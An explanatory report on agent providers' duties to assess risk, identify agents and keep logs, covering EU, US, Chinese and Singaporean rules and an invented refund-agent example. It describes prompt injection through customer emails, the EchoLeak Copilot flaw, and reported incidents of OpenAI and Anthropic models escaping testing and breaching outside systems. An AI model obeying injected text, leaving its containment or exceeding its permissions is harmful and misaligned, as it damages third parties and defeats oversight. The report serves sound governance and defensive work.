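# Duties of AI agent providers: assessing risk, identifying agents and keeping logs

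## What an agent provider is and what the three duties are for

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning steps and acting through tools, without approval for each step. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a payment interface, a browser or a mailbox. The agent provider is the company that builds the agent and offers it under its own name. It may or may not have made the AI model the agent runs on.

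Agents send emails, move money and fill in forms on websites whose owners never agreed to deal with them. Lawmakers and researchers therefore want agent providers to work out and test how an agent could cause damage, let outsiders find out whose agent they are dealing with, and keep records that let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did. Parts of these duties are law for some agents, while other parts are proposals or voluntary practice.

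### What makes software an agent

An AI agent's output takes effect directly, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions produces text and a person decides what to do with it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five features that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and puts them in order. It calls outside tools, which the researchers consider the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out the intermediate steps without a person confirming each one. It changes something outside itself, such as by sending an email or executing a transaction. Finally, it checks the results and adjusts the plan, sometimes by retrying or handing the case to a human.

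*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses a narrower definition. It requires autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the environment and generality. In practice, a product must make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, choose among its tools and handle vague instructions. The Index also excludes agents built for a single field. An agent that only handles returned goods would fall outside it, yet that agent can still send money to the wrong person, so the broader list from Nannini and colleagues is the better guide to which providers should have duties.

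Autonomy comes in degrees, and the same product's autonomy can change over time. Staufer and colleagues found that business agents often have two phases. People first configure the triggers, actions and limits. Once in service, many of these agents start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, with nobody involved while the task runs.

### The refund agent and the parties around it

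In this invented example, three companies have different roles. One makes a model, a small company builds a customer-service agent on it, and an online retailer uses the agent. The agent handles 40,000 tasks a month. It reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds of up to €200 and books couriers on outside websites to collect returned goods. That is nearly one task a minute, day and night, so no employee approves them individually.

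| Role | In the example | What it decides | What it can see of a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider: makes the AI model | The company behind the model | How to train the model, and its general safeguards | Text passing through the model, for as long as it keeps that text |
| Agent provider: builds the agent and offers it under its own name | The small company | Instructions, tools, permissions and limits | Every step, from the email to the courier booking |
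| Deployer: puts the agent to work in its own business | The retailer | Whether to use the agent, and under what refund policy | Its own orders, payments and mailbox |
| Principal: the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | Also the retailer | The goal | The same as the deployer |
| Third party: anyone affected who has no contract with the agent provider | Customers and courier firms | Nothing about the agent | The message, refund or booking that reaches them |

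The retailer fills two roles here because the agent acts on its behalf. With a personal shopping assistant, the principal would be the shopper. A customer of the retailer is not the agent's principal, even though her email starts the task. The distinction matters because an email can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Customers are third parties, like the courier firms, because they have a contract with the retailer but not with the small company.

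One company can be both model provider and agent provider, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT Agent, but most agent companies provide only the agent. In the Index, only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the other agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

### Why the duties fall mainly on the agent provider

The agent provider decides what the agent can do. It writes the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model and the tools), and it chooses the tools. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes an inadequate system prompt, faulty scaffolding and more tool access than the task needs among the possible causes of agent incidents. The paper mentions an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and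 left the computer unusable. Without that access, the same mistake by the model would only have produced bad text.

If the €200 refund limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, a cleverly worded email may get the agent to exceed it. The limit holds whatever the model produces if the provider's payment code rejects every larger amount. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes ServiceNow's AI Passport, a commercial product that places the limits outside the model. The product's demonstration used an agent with permission to refund less than $25.

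The provider can also see more of what an agent does than anyone else involved. Suppose a customer emails a retailer to say that her kettle arrived cracked. The provider's software fetches the email and passes it to the model, which returns a request to look up the order. The software runs the look-up, passes the result back to the model, and handles the refund and the courier booking in the same way. The courier's website receives only a completed form, and the retailer finds a refund in its accounts and a reply in its mailbox. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that whoever runs an agent can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while the operator of a tool sees only what concerns its own service.

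The model provider's servers process most of this text, but the company may not have it when someone asks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for longer when they violated its usage policies. They also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. Even a complete copy would leave gaps, because the agent provider's code can take some steps, such as blocking a payment, without using the model.

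Another argument is fairness. A policy brief from the think tank interface proposes a five-level scale of autonomy. For narrow agents under close supervision, liability stays largely with the user. As the user's control shrinks, liability should move towards developers and other upstream companies, since they are best placed to prevent harm. The retailer in the example can stop using the refund agent but cannot rewrite the code that pays the refunds.

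This reasoning works less well when customers assemble the agent themselves. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined closely, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. If the retailer could connect new tools to the refund agent, the provider's assessment would soon be out of date. A small provider also cannot inspect how another company trained the model behind its agent, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for model developers in particular.

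These are good reasons to put obligations on model providers and deployers too, and to make them share information. They are weaker reasons to relieve the agent provider of its duties. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation of the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance, because the risk depends on which tools the agent has and how freely it may use them. In the refund example, only the small company knows both. The main gap is that duties on agent providers don't cover a person who downloads an open model and assembles an agent at home, because that agent has no provider.

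### How the three duties depend on each other

Risk assessment establishes which of an agent's actions matter, identification links an action to a provider, and logs (time-ordered records of what the agent received, decided and did) show what happened. For example, if a courier firm found that a refund agent had spent the weekend booking pick-ups no customer wanted, identification would link the bookings to the agent's provider, and the logs would show what led the agent to make them.

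An agent identifier is data that shows which agent, version or provider is behind an action. If the bookings carry no identifier, they look like orders from an ordinary browser, and the courier firm does not know whom to call. It can absorb the loss or block everything that seems automated, including agents doing legitimate work. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites the security vendor Arkose Labs, which found that in 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate, the website received no verified information about the agent's identity or the party behind it. Arkose has a commercial interest in the problem and classified the sessions itself, so the figure is at best a rough indication.

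In a much graver case in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not realise that its evaluation was connected to the breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. An identifier might not have helped, since an agent that has found its own way onto the internet may stop labelling its traffic. But the case shows how much a victim who cannot link an agent to its provider depends on the provider coming forward, which can take months. OpenAI told an Australian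 agency about a model's entry into a Medicare statistics portal nearly three months after the event (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

Now suppose the courier firm does reach the small company, but the company has no logs. It cannot tell whether a malicious email, wrong addresses in the retailer's order data, or an error by the model caused the bookings. Each cause would call for a different repair and might mean a different party has to pay. Asking the agent is no substitute for logs. Neely observes that an agent will readily explain a transaction, but that its explanation is worth very little in a dispute. Ezell and colleagues add that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its action.

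Ezell and colleagues also used public information to examine EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the assistant had failed to tell the hidden commands apart from the user's requests, or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. To find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate, they would have needed the activity logs, reasoning traces and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

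Failing to assess risk causes problems earlier, because the provider may not know which actions need limits, identifiers or logs. If it never asked how courier bookings could go wrong, it might log every refund in detail because refunds move money, but treat the bookings as harmless. It would then set no limit on their number, attach no identifier to them and keep no record of them. Logging everything is a poor solution, because detailed logs cost money to store and analyse and contain a lot of customers' personal data. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting data in proportion to the risk, which a provider can do only after estimating that risk.

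Risk assessment in turn depends on the other two duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, argues that even extensive assessments cannot fully anticipate failures that emerge only in novel situations or when several agents interact. When such a failure occurs, identifying the agent lets a complaint reach the right company, and the logs explain what happened, so the company can include the failure in its next round of tests.

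### Where the idea comes from

Two of the three duties go back in large part to *Visibility into AI Agents*, which Chan and colleagues presented at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. By visibility they meant information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. Their model was the way people keep an eye on others who act for them: employers review their staff's work, and shareholders rely on audits. (Their "deployer" runs an agent and serves it to users, so it corresponds roughly to the agent provider here, and the retailer would be one of its users.)

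The paper examined three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could be as simple as a header on a web request. It could point to one particular agent or only signal that some agent was involved, and it could link to an "agent card" with test results, permissions and the companies responsible. Real-time monitoring meant software that watches an agent's actions and flags or stops the bad ones as they occur, without needing to store anything. Activity logs would help people investigate afterwards. Chan and colleagues did not include assessment before release. They concentrated on agents already in use because tests before release do not account for what users and deployers later do with an agent, such as connecting it to new tools.

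They did not call for immediate adoption of the measures. They warned that if agents handle much of people's affairs, information about agents becomes information about their users, which governments or companies could abuse for surveillance. They wanted more research into the measures and ways of limiting these harms.

Later work made the case more strongly, with *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calling adequate visibility a priority for both developers and regulators. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Hadfield and Anderljung (2025) argued that better-behaved models cannot assure the other side of a transaction that some human will be held accountable if a user instructs an agent to do something illegal. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) wrote that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. They compared agent identifiers to licence plates, which mean little in themselves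 but let an injured party trace the vehicle to a person.

Practice was well behind these proposals at the end of 2025. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 21 had no documented default for disclosing that they were AI, only seven had published stable identifiers that a website could check, and 25 had no disclosed internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues counted only public information, so some companies may have done more testing than they disclosed. But unpublished identifiers are of no use to website owners, who cannot look them up.

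## Working out which rules bind a provider

To work out how much of this the law requires, a provider should first establish where it offers the agent, which determines which laws to check. It should then establish what customers use the agent for, which determines most of what those laws require, and finally whether it also makes the underlying model, since that adds further duties.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Lawmakers postponed some of those stages in July 2026.

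### Where the provider offers the agent

Under Article 2, the AI Act binds any company that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also covers systems whose output is used in the EU (*Regulating AI Agents*). A small company in Toronto that sold its refund agent to a retailer in Lyon would have to comply.

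The Act has no legal category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It defines a general-purpose AI model, roughly, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, these definitions are enough to cover agents, so the rules for AI systems and models apply to them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports a similar view from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief.

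Lawmakers did not add a definition when they amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. "Agentic AI" appears once, undefined, under "emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that shows which kinds of system a testing body may assess.

A company also has to check whether it is the provider. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and then offers it or puts it into service under its own name. If the retailer commissioned a refund agent from a contractor and ran it under its own brand, the retailer would be the provider. A deployer can also become a provider later. Under Article 25, a retailer that used the refund agent to screen job applicants would take on the provider's duties, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk. The small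 company would then have to cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The Omnibus added breaches of this duty to the offences that carry a fine.

### What customers use the agent for

The Act bans a few practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025, regardless of the product.

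Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) names AI agents among the systems concerned. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

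The European Commission has published guidelines on these duties, which explain the law without adding to it. In July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The web page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

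The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Providers of these must run a risk management process (Article 9), build in automatic logging (Article 12), make human oversight possible, and meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system is high-risk if it falls under one of two headings:

- It serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. These rules apply from 2 December 2027.
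- It is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. These rules apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to postpone both groups of rules because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not yet in place. The standards are meant to turn general requirements into specifications a company can build to. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of the year. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when enforcement began, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

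Article 6(3) exempts an agent that appears to fall under Annex III from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people never qualify. An agent that only books interview rooms might qualify, but one that ranks applicants by their CVs would not. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasoning before release, register the system, and show authorities the assessment if they ask.

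The Omnibus also keeps a generous exemption for older systems. A provider that lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a rival launched five weeks later. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how much the exemption helps agent providers, because they change their products often. Swapping the underlying model, or letting the agent reject candidates where it previously only ranked them, would plausibly count as a significant change, but the regulation gives no examples.

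### Whether the provider also makes the model

When an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the agent system are regulated separately, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The model provider is responsible for the model, and the agent provider for the system built on it. An agent provider does not become a model provider by writing a system prompt, connecting tools or lightly retraining the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers suggest treating a company as a model provider if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

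Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and share some of the documentation with companies that build on the model. If the maker withholds this information from the small company behind the refund agent, the company can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, through a channel the office set up for such companies.

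Further duties apply to makers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models, and it notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Under Article 55, the maker must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this and covers the model's use in agents. A company that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it meets the same duties.

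### Three agents compared

Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents like the refund agent under the transparency rules, not the high-risk rules. The high-risk rules would apply if the retailer had the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, because assessing creditworthiness is on the Annex III list.

The second agent screens CVs, ranks applicants and arranges interviews. Its provider also uses another company's model. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so this agent is high-risk.

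The third is a general assistant that browses the web and fills in forms. The company that sells it also trained the model behind it, which carries systemic risk.

| | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | Assistant from a maker of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that people are dealing with AI | Law since 2 August 2026 | Law since 2 August 2026 | Law since 2 August 2026 |
| Risk assessment under the AI Act | Voluntary | Law from 2 December 2027 | Law for the model since August 2025; voluntary for the agent |
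| Logs of the agent's actions under the AI Act | Voluntary | Law from 2 December 2027 | Voluntary, though the company must document serious incidents |
| Supervisor | National authority | National authority | AI Office |

The Act requires logging only for the recruitment agent, and that requirement does not yet apply. The Act will still not require logging for the refund agent after 2027. The assistant's provider must keep records of serious incidents involving its model, but these cover failures, not the agent's ordinary actions. If customers could use the assistant to screen job applicants and the provider marketed it for that purpose, the provider would have the high-risk duties as well as those for the model.

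Other EU laws still apply to all three. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the names, addresses and complaints in the refund agent's emails. It can require the company to keep a register of the kinds of data it processes and for what purposes, but that register would not show why the agent paid a particular customer. For the recruitment agent, the GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone.

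### Who enforces the Act

National authorities supervise most agents. The AI Office alone supervises an agent when the same company or corporate group makes both the agent and its general-purpose model, except in some areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

Fines for breaking the transparency or high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A small provider with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

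For agents under its supervision, the AI Office can demand information, enter business premises in the EU, copy records, and order a company to explain its system or give access to it. A company that defies a binding order risks a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office can also order a company to retain data needed to check compliance, but this doesn't replace a logging duty, because the order cannot recover logs the company never made.

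The office has had separate powers over model providers since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists powers to access models for evaluation, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers in full. The cases concern the Hugging Face breach and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations. The two companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg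 reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed to January. However, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company releases a model, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore conclude that the AI Office has no authority over the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

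Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it requires makers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. That argument is strongest if the company had already released the model. For an unreleased model, the exclusion is a serious obstacle. The Commission could also point out that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and that definition does not fit an escape from a laboratory well.

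The small company behind the refund agent gains little from the exclusion, however this dispute is resolved. The exclusion can cover tests on invented emails before release, but once the agent handles real customers' complaints, even as a pilot, the company should assume that the Act applies.

### Whether the Act fits agents

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. The Act's accuracy requirement depends on outputs being either right or wrong, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and may have no single correct answer. The Act also requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but stopping an agent doesn't undo a payment it has already made. The cybersecurity rules name older types of attack, such as training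 data poisoning, but not prompt injection. Only model providers have to address deliberate misuse, although the agent provider chooses the tools that a misuser would exploit.

*Regulating AI Agents*, which Gardhouse and Oueslati wrote with Noam Kolt, traces such problems to three assumptions made by the Act's drafters: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. An agent that gains new tools or learns from its interactions fits all three poorly.

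Nannini and colleagues reply that lawmakers left the category out deliberately, describing what AI systems do so that they would not have to rewrite the law for every new design. The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers an agent that asks permission for every step as well as one that never asks. An agent that sends emails or moves money influences its environment. The risk management standard now in preparation also requires providers to take a system's autonomy into account. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On their reading, the Act would keep some agents off the market once the high-risk rules apply.

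The reply is convincing on scope, which the critics concede, but less convincing on content. Nannini and colleagues themselves found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, so providers had to interpret the requirements on their own. Gardhouse and Oueslati want such guidance, along with standards that address agents explicitly, and neither would require a new legal category.

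Better standards would not affect the refund agent, because the requirements in dispute bind only high-risk systems. Although this agent moves money, its provider has no duty under the Act to assess the risk of wrong refunds or log the payments. The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, and customer service is not on its list of high-risk uses. To close this gap, lawmakers would have to extend the list or tie some duties to what an agent can do, such as moving money.

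### The United States, China and Singapore

A provider that also sells outside the EU has to work out which rules apply in each market. The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in any industry, so it could act against a provider that advertises safeguards its agent lacks. But the general ban on deception does not require the provider to test the agent or keep logs. Bills in Congress, such as the AI AGENT Act, are not binding unless they become law.

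State laws go further, mostly for large model developers and for hiring. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The refund agent's provider trains no model, so neither law applies to it. California also forbids bots that hide what they are in order to sell something, but this does not cover the refund agent because paying a refund is not a sale.

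The recruitment agent would face more rules. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires an independent bias audit before employers use certain automated hiring tools. California's employment regulations have required employers since October 2025 to preserve data from automated hiring decisions. This duty falls mainly on the employer and does not require a log of every step. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk systems in 2024 but has since postponed it, so a provider needs to check the current text. In December 2025 a presidential order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not repeal those laws, and companies must comply with them until a court or Congress intervenes.

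China's Interim Measures of August 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public, and require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from those that could influence public opinion. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs of network operation and security events, whatever their service is for. These logs may show that the refund agent contacted a payment system, but not what led it to do so.

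Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It advises companies to assess risks in advance, limit an agent's access to tools and data, make named people accountable, and test and monitor the agent. Companies that handle personal data must still comply with Singapore's data protection law.

| Duty | EU | United States | China | Singapore |
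|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Law for systemic-risk models; law for high-risk agents from December 2027 or August 2028 | State law for the largest model developers; local bias audits for some hiring tools | Law for public services that could influence opinion | Voluntary |
| Identify the agent | Law since August 2026, but only to disclose that it is AI | State law in some situations | Law on labelling generated content since September 2025 | Voluntary |
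| Keep logs | Law for high-risk agents from December 2027 or August 2028 | No general duty; California requires employers to keep hiring data | Law on network logs | Voluntary |

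## Mapping how the agent could cause damage

A risk assessment for an agent has four steps. The provider lists everything the agent can do, traces how those actions could lead to losses, ranks the results, and assigns a safeguard and a responsible person to each serious one. The AI Act does not require this assessment for the refund agent, but the steps are the same for an agent the law does cover.

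### Listing what the agent can do

Nannini and colleagues regard an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people as the provider's basic task. They put it before legal classification. For the refund agent, the inventory might start like this:

| Action | Data it uses | System it reaches | People affected | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
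| Read an email | The message and its attachments | Retailer's mailbox | Customer, anyone the message mentions | Nothing to undo, but the text can steer later actions |
| Look up an order | Name, address, purchases | Order database | Customer | Nothing to undo unless the data leaks |
| Pay a refund of up to €200 | Order, payment details, refund policy | Payment interface | Customer, retailer | Only if the recipient returns the money |
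| Send a reply | Message and order data | Retailer's mailbox | Customer | No |
| Book a courier | Name, address, parcel size | Courier's website | Customer, courier firm | Usually, until the driver sets off |

The list should cover every action the agent's access permits, including actions outside its instructions. If the mailbox login also lets the agent delete messages or forward them to any address, the table needs two more rows. Often the provider can remove such an action instead of analysing it. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, an agent that summarises emails gets an interface for reading them but none for sending or deleting them.

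The inventory should also include the agent's memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, February 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes a customer-service agent that keeps details of all its cases in one long-term memory. A customer could use prompt injection to extract personal data about other customers or the company's staff.

### Three ways of finding pathways

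A damage pathway is a chain of events that leads from a cause, through an action by the agent, to a loss for someone. The provider can take the actions from the inventory but still has to find the causes and the losses.

The quickest way to map how an agent could cause damage is to use a checklist of known problems. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common security flaws, released one for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links most of its ten entries to real incidents. For example, "Agent goal hijack" covers EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw. Other entries include misuse of legitimate tools, stolen credentials, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and polished explanations that persuade people to approve harmful actions.

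A small company can work through such a list quickly, and the first entry would lead it to consider prompt injection in customers' emails. But most entries describe attacks. Cascading failures and rogue agents are exceptions, but neither would readily make anyone think of a badly worded refund policy. A general list also doesn't cover a particular agent's payment limits or customers.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the agent's components. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), analysts examine how each component can fail, then identify the causes, effects and possible preventive measures. An extended version also ranks the failures by severity and probability. In the refund agent, the order look-up might time out after a payment, so the agent starts again and pays twice. The courier's website might change its layout, so the agent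 types the house number into the wrong field.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to AI by pairing each type of failure with the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would contain it. For a failing tool, the signal is a jump in tool errors, and one control is a circuit breaker, which cuts the tool off automatically.

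Analysing each component separately misses damage that occurs when every component works. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. They therefore also analyse the agent's working loop, its conduct and its links with other agents. This helps, but the method then involves much more than listing components.

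In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles, analysts start with possible losses and work back to the hazardous conditions that could produce each one. They then identify the unsafe control actions (commands that would create those conditions) and define constraints that rule them out. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies these steps to AI tools that carry out safety analyses.

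A command can be unsafe because the system gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it when it should, gives it at the wrong moment, or stops or continues it at the wrong time. Even with no attacker and no broken part, the refund agent could pay for goods that don't qualify, refuse a refund to a customer who is owed one, pay before the goods come back, or keep booking couriers after a customer has cancelled.

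Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, map how an agent that resolves calendar conflicts could cause damage. They list the people affected, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. They then look for behaviour that could cause that leak. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to the user's colleagues, even though all its tools work and nobody has attacked it.

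From this, Doshi and colleagues derive a rule that software can enforce: no outgoing email may contain data that is private to someone other than the recipient. They tested a formal model of the agent with a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks when the model had no such rules, but none once they were added. This result applies to the model of the design, and a real agent would also need correctly labelled data, because the rule can't protect a private calendar entry that is labelled "public".

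STPA takes more work than the other two methods, and its results depend on who does it. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) lists complexity and inconsistent expert judgement among STPA's limitations. The method also does not estimate how often events will happen. However, it can find problems outside the software. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that it could reveal sources of harm in both the development and the operation of AI systems. For the refund agent, such an analysis might reveal that nobody at the retailer is responsible for telling the provider when the refund policy changes.

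A small provider could reasonably use the checklist for the whole agent, FMEA for its connections to outside systems, and STPA for actions that are hard to undo, here refunds and emails. An outside judge can check whether the assessment includes ways the agent could cause damage without an attacker or a broken part. If it includes none, the provider probably used only the checklist.

### The Spanish authority's "rule of 2"

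The AEPD recommends a simple test before any detailed analysis. Without human supervision, an agent should not do all three of these things: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive data, and act automatically. The rule comes from browser security, and Meta and others have adapted it to agents. The AEPD gives the example of an email agent that reads messages from anyone, can open its user's confidential files, and replies on its own. One malicious message could make it send those files to a stranger.

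The refund agent also combines all three. Under the rule, the small company would have to give up one of them:

- **Automatic action.** A person would approve every refund, reply and booking. At one minute per task, 40,000 tasks would take 667 hours a month, or about four full-time employees.
- **Untrusted input.** The agent would accept only information whose integrity the company can assure. Logged-in customers could choose their order and the reason for the return from fixed menus. They could still lie about a cracked kettle, but they couldn't slip instructions into a menu.
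- **Sensitive data.** The agent would lose access to personal data. That isn't practical here, because it needs an address to send a courier.

Menus are the most practical option. If the retailer insists on ordinary email, the provider has to show in some other way that the remaining risk is small.

The AEPD calls the rule a minimum that concerns only cybersecurity. An agent can satisfy it and still base decisions on outdated or biased information. The menus would largely prevent the first of the two pathways below but would not affect the second.

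### Two pathways for the refund agent

In the first pathway, somebody hides an instruction in an email to make the agent pay a refund that isn't due. Suppose that 0.1% of the 40,000 monthly emails carry a prompt injection, that the agent obeys 5% of those, and that half of the resulting refunds slip past the checks:

40,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1

That is one wrongful refund a month, which costs at most €200. The provider would have to replace the assumed rates with test results and counts from real mail.

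In the second pathway, the retailer changes its policy so that customers may keep damaged goods worth less than €100 and still get their money back. The agent applies the new rule to every request for an item under €100, damaged or not. The mistake affects 10% of tasks and lasts two days before anyone notices. The agent handles about 1,333 tasks a day, and the average refund is €80:

1,333 × 2 × 0.10 ≈ 267 refunds, and 267 × €80 ≈ €21,000

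Each of these payments is below the €200 limit, so the payment code allows them all. Digital Today reports a similar case, described by an IBM executive, in which a customer-service agent ignored its company's policy and approved refunds on its own. It also reports that a beverage maker's system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

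#### Why the average misleads

Pan and colleagues give a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They add that severity in agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. An average can hide a rare, large loss, as the two pathways show. If the policy error happens once in ten years, it costs an average of €178 a month, less than the €200 from prompt injection, so a provider that ranked pathways by average cost would put the €21,000 loss second.

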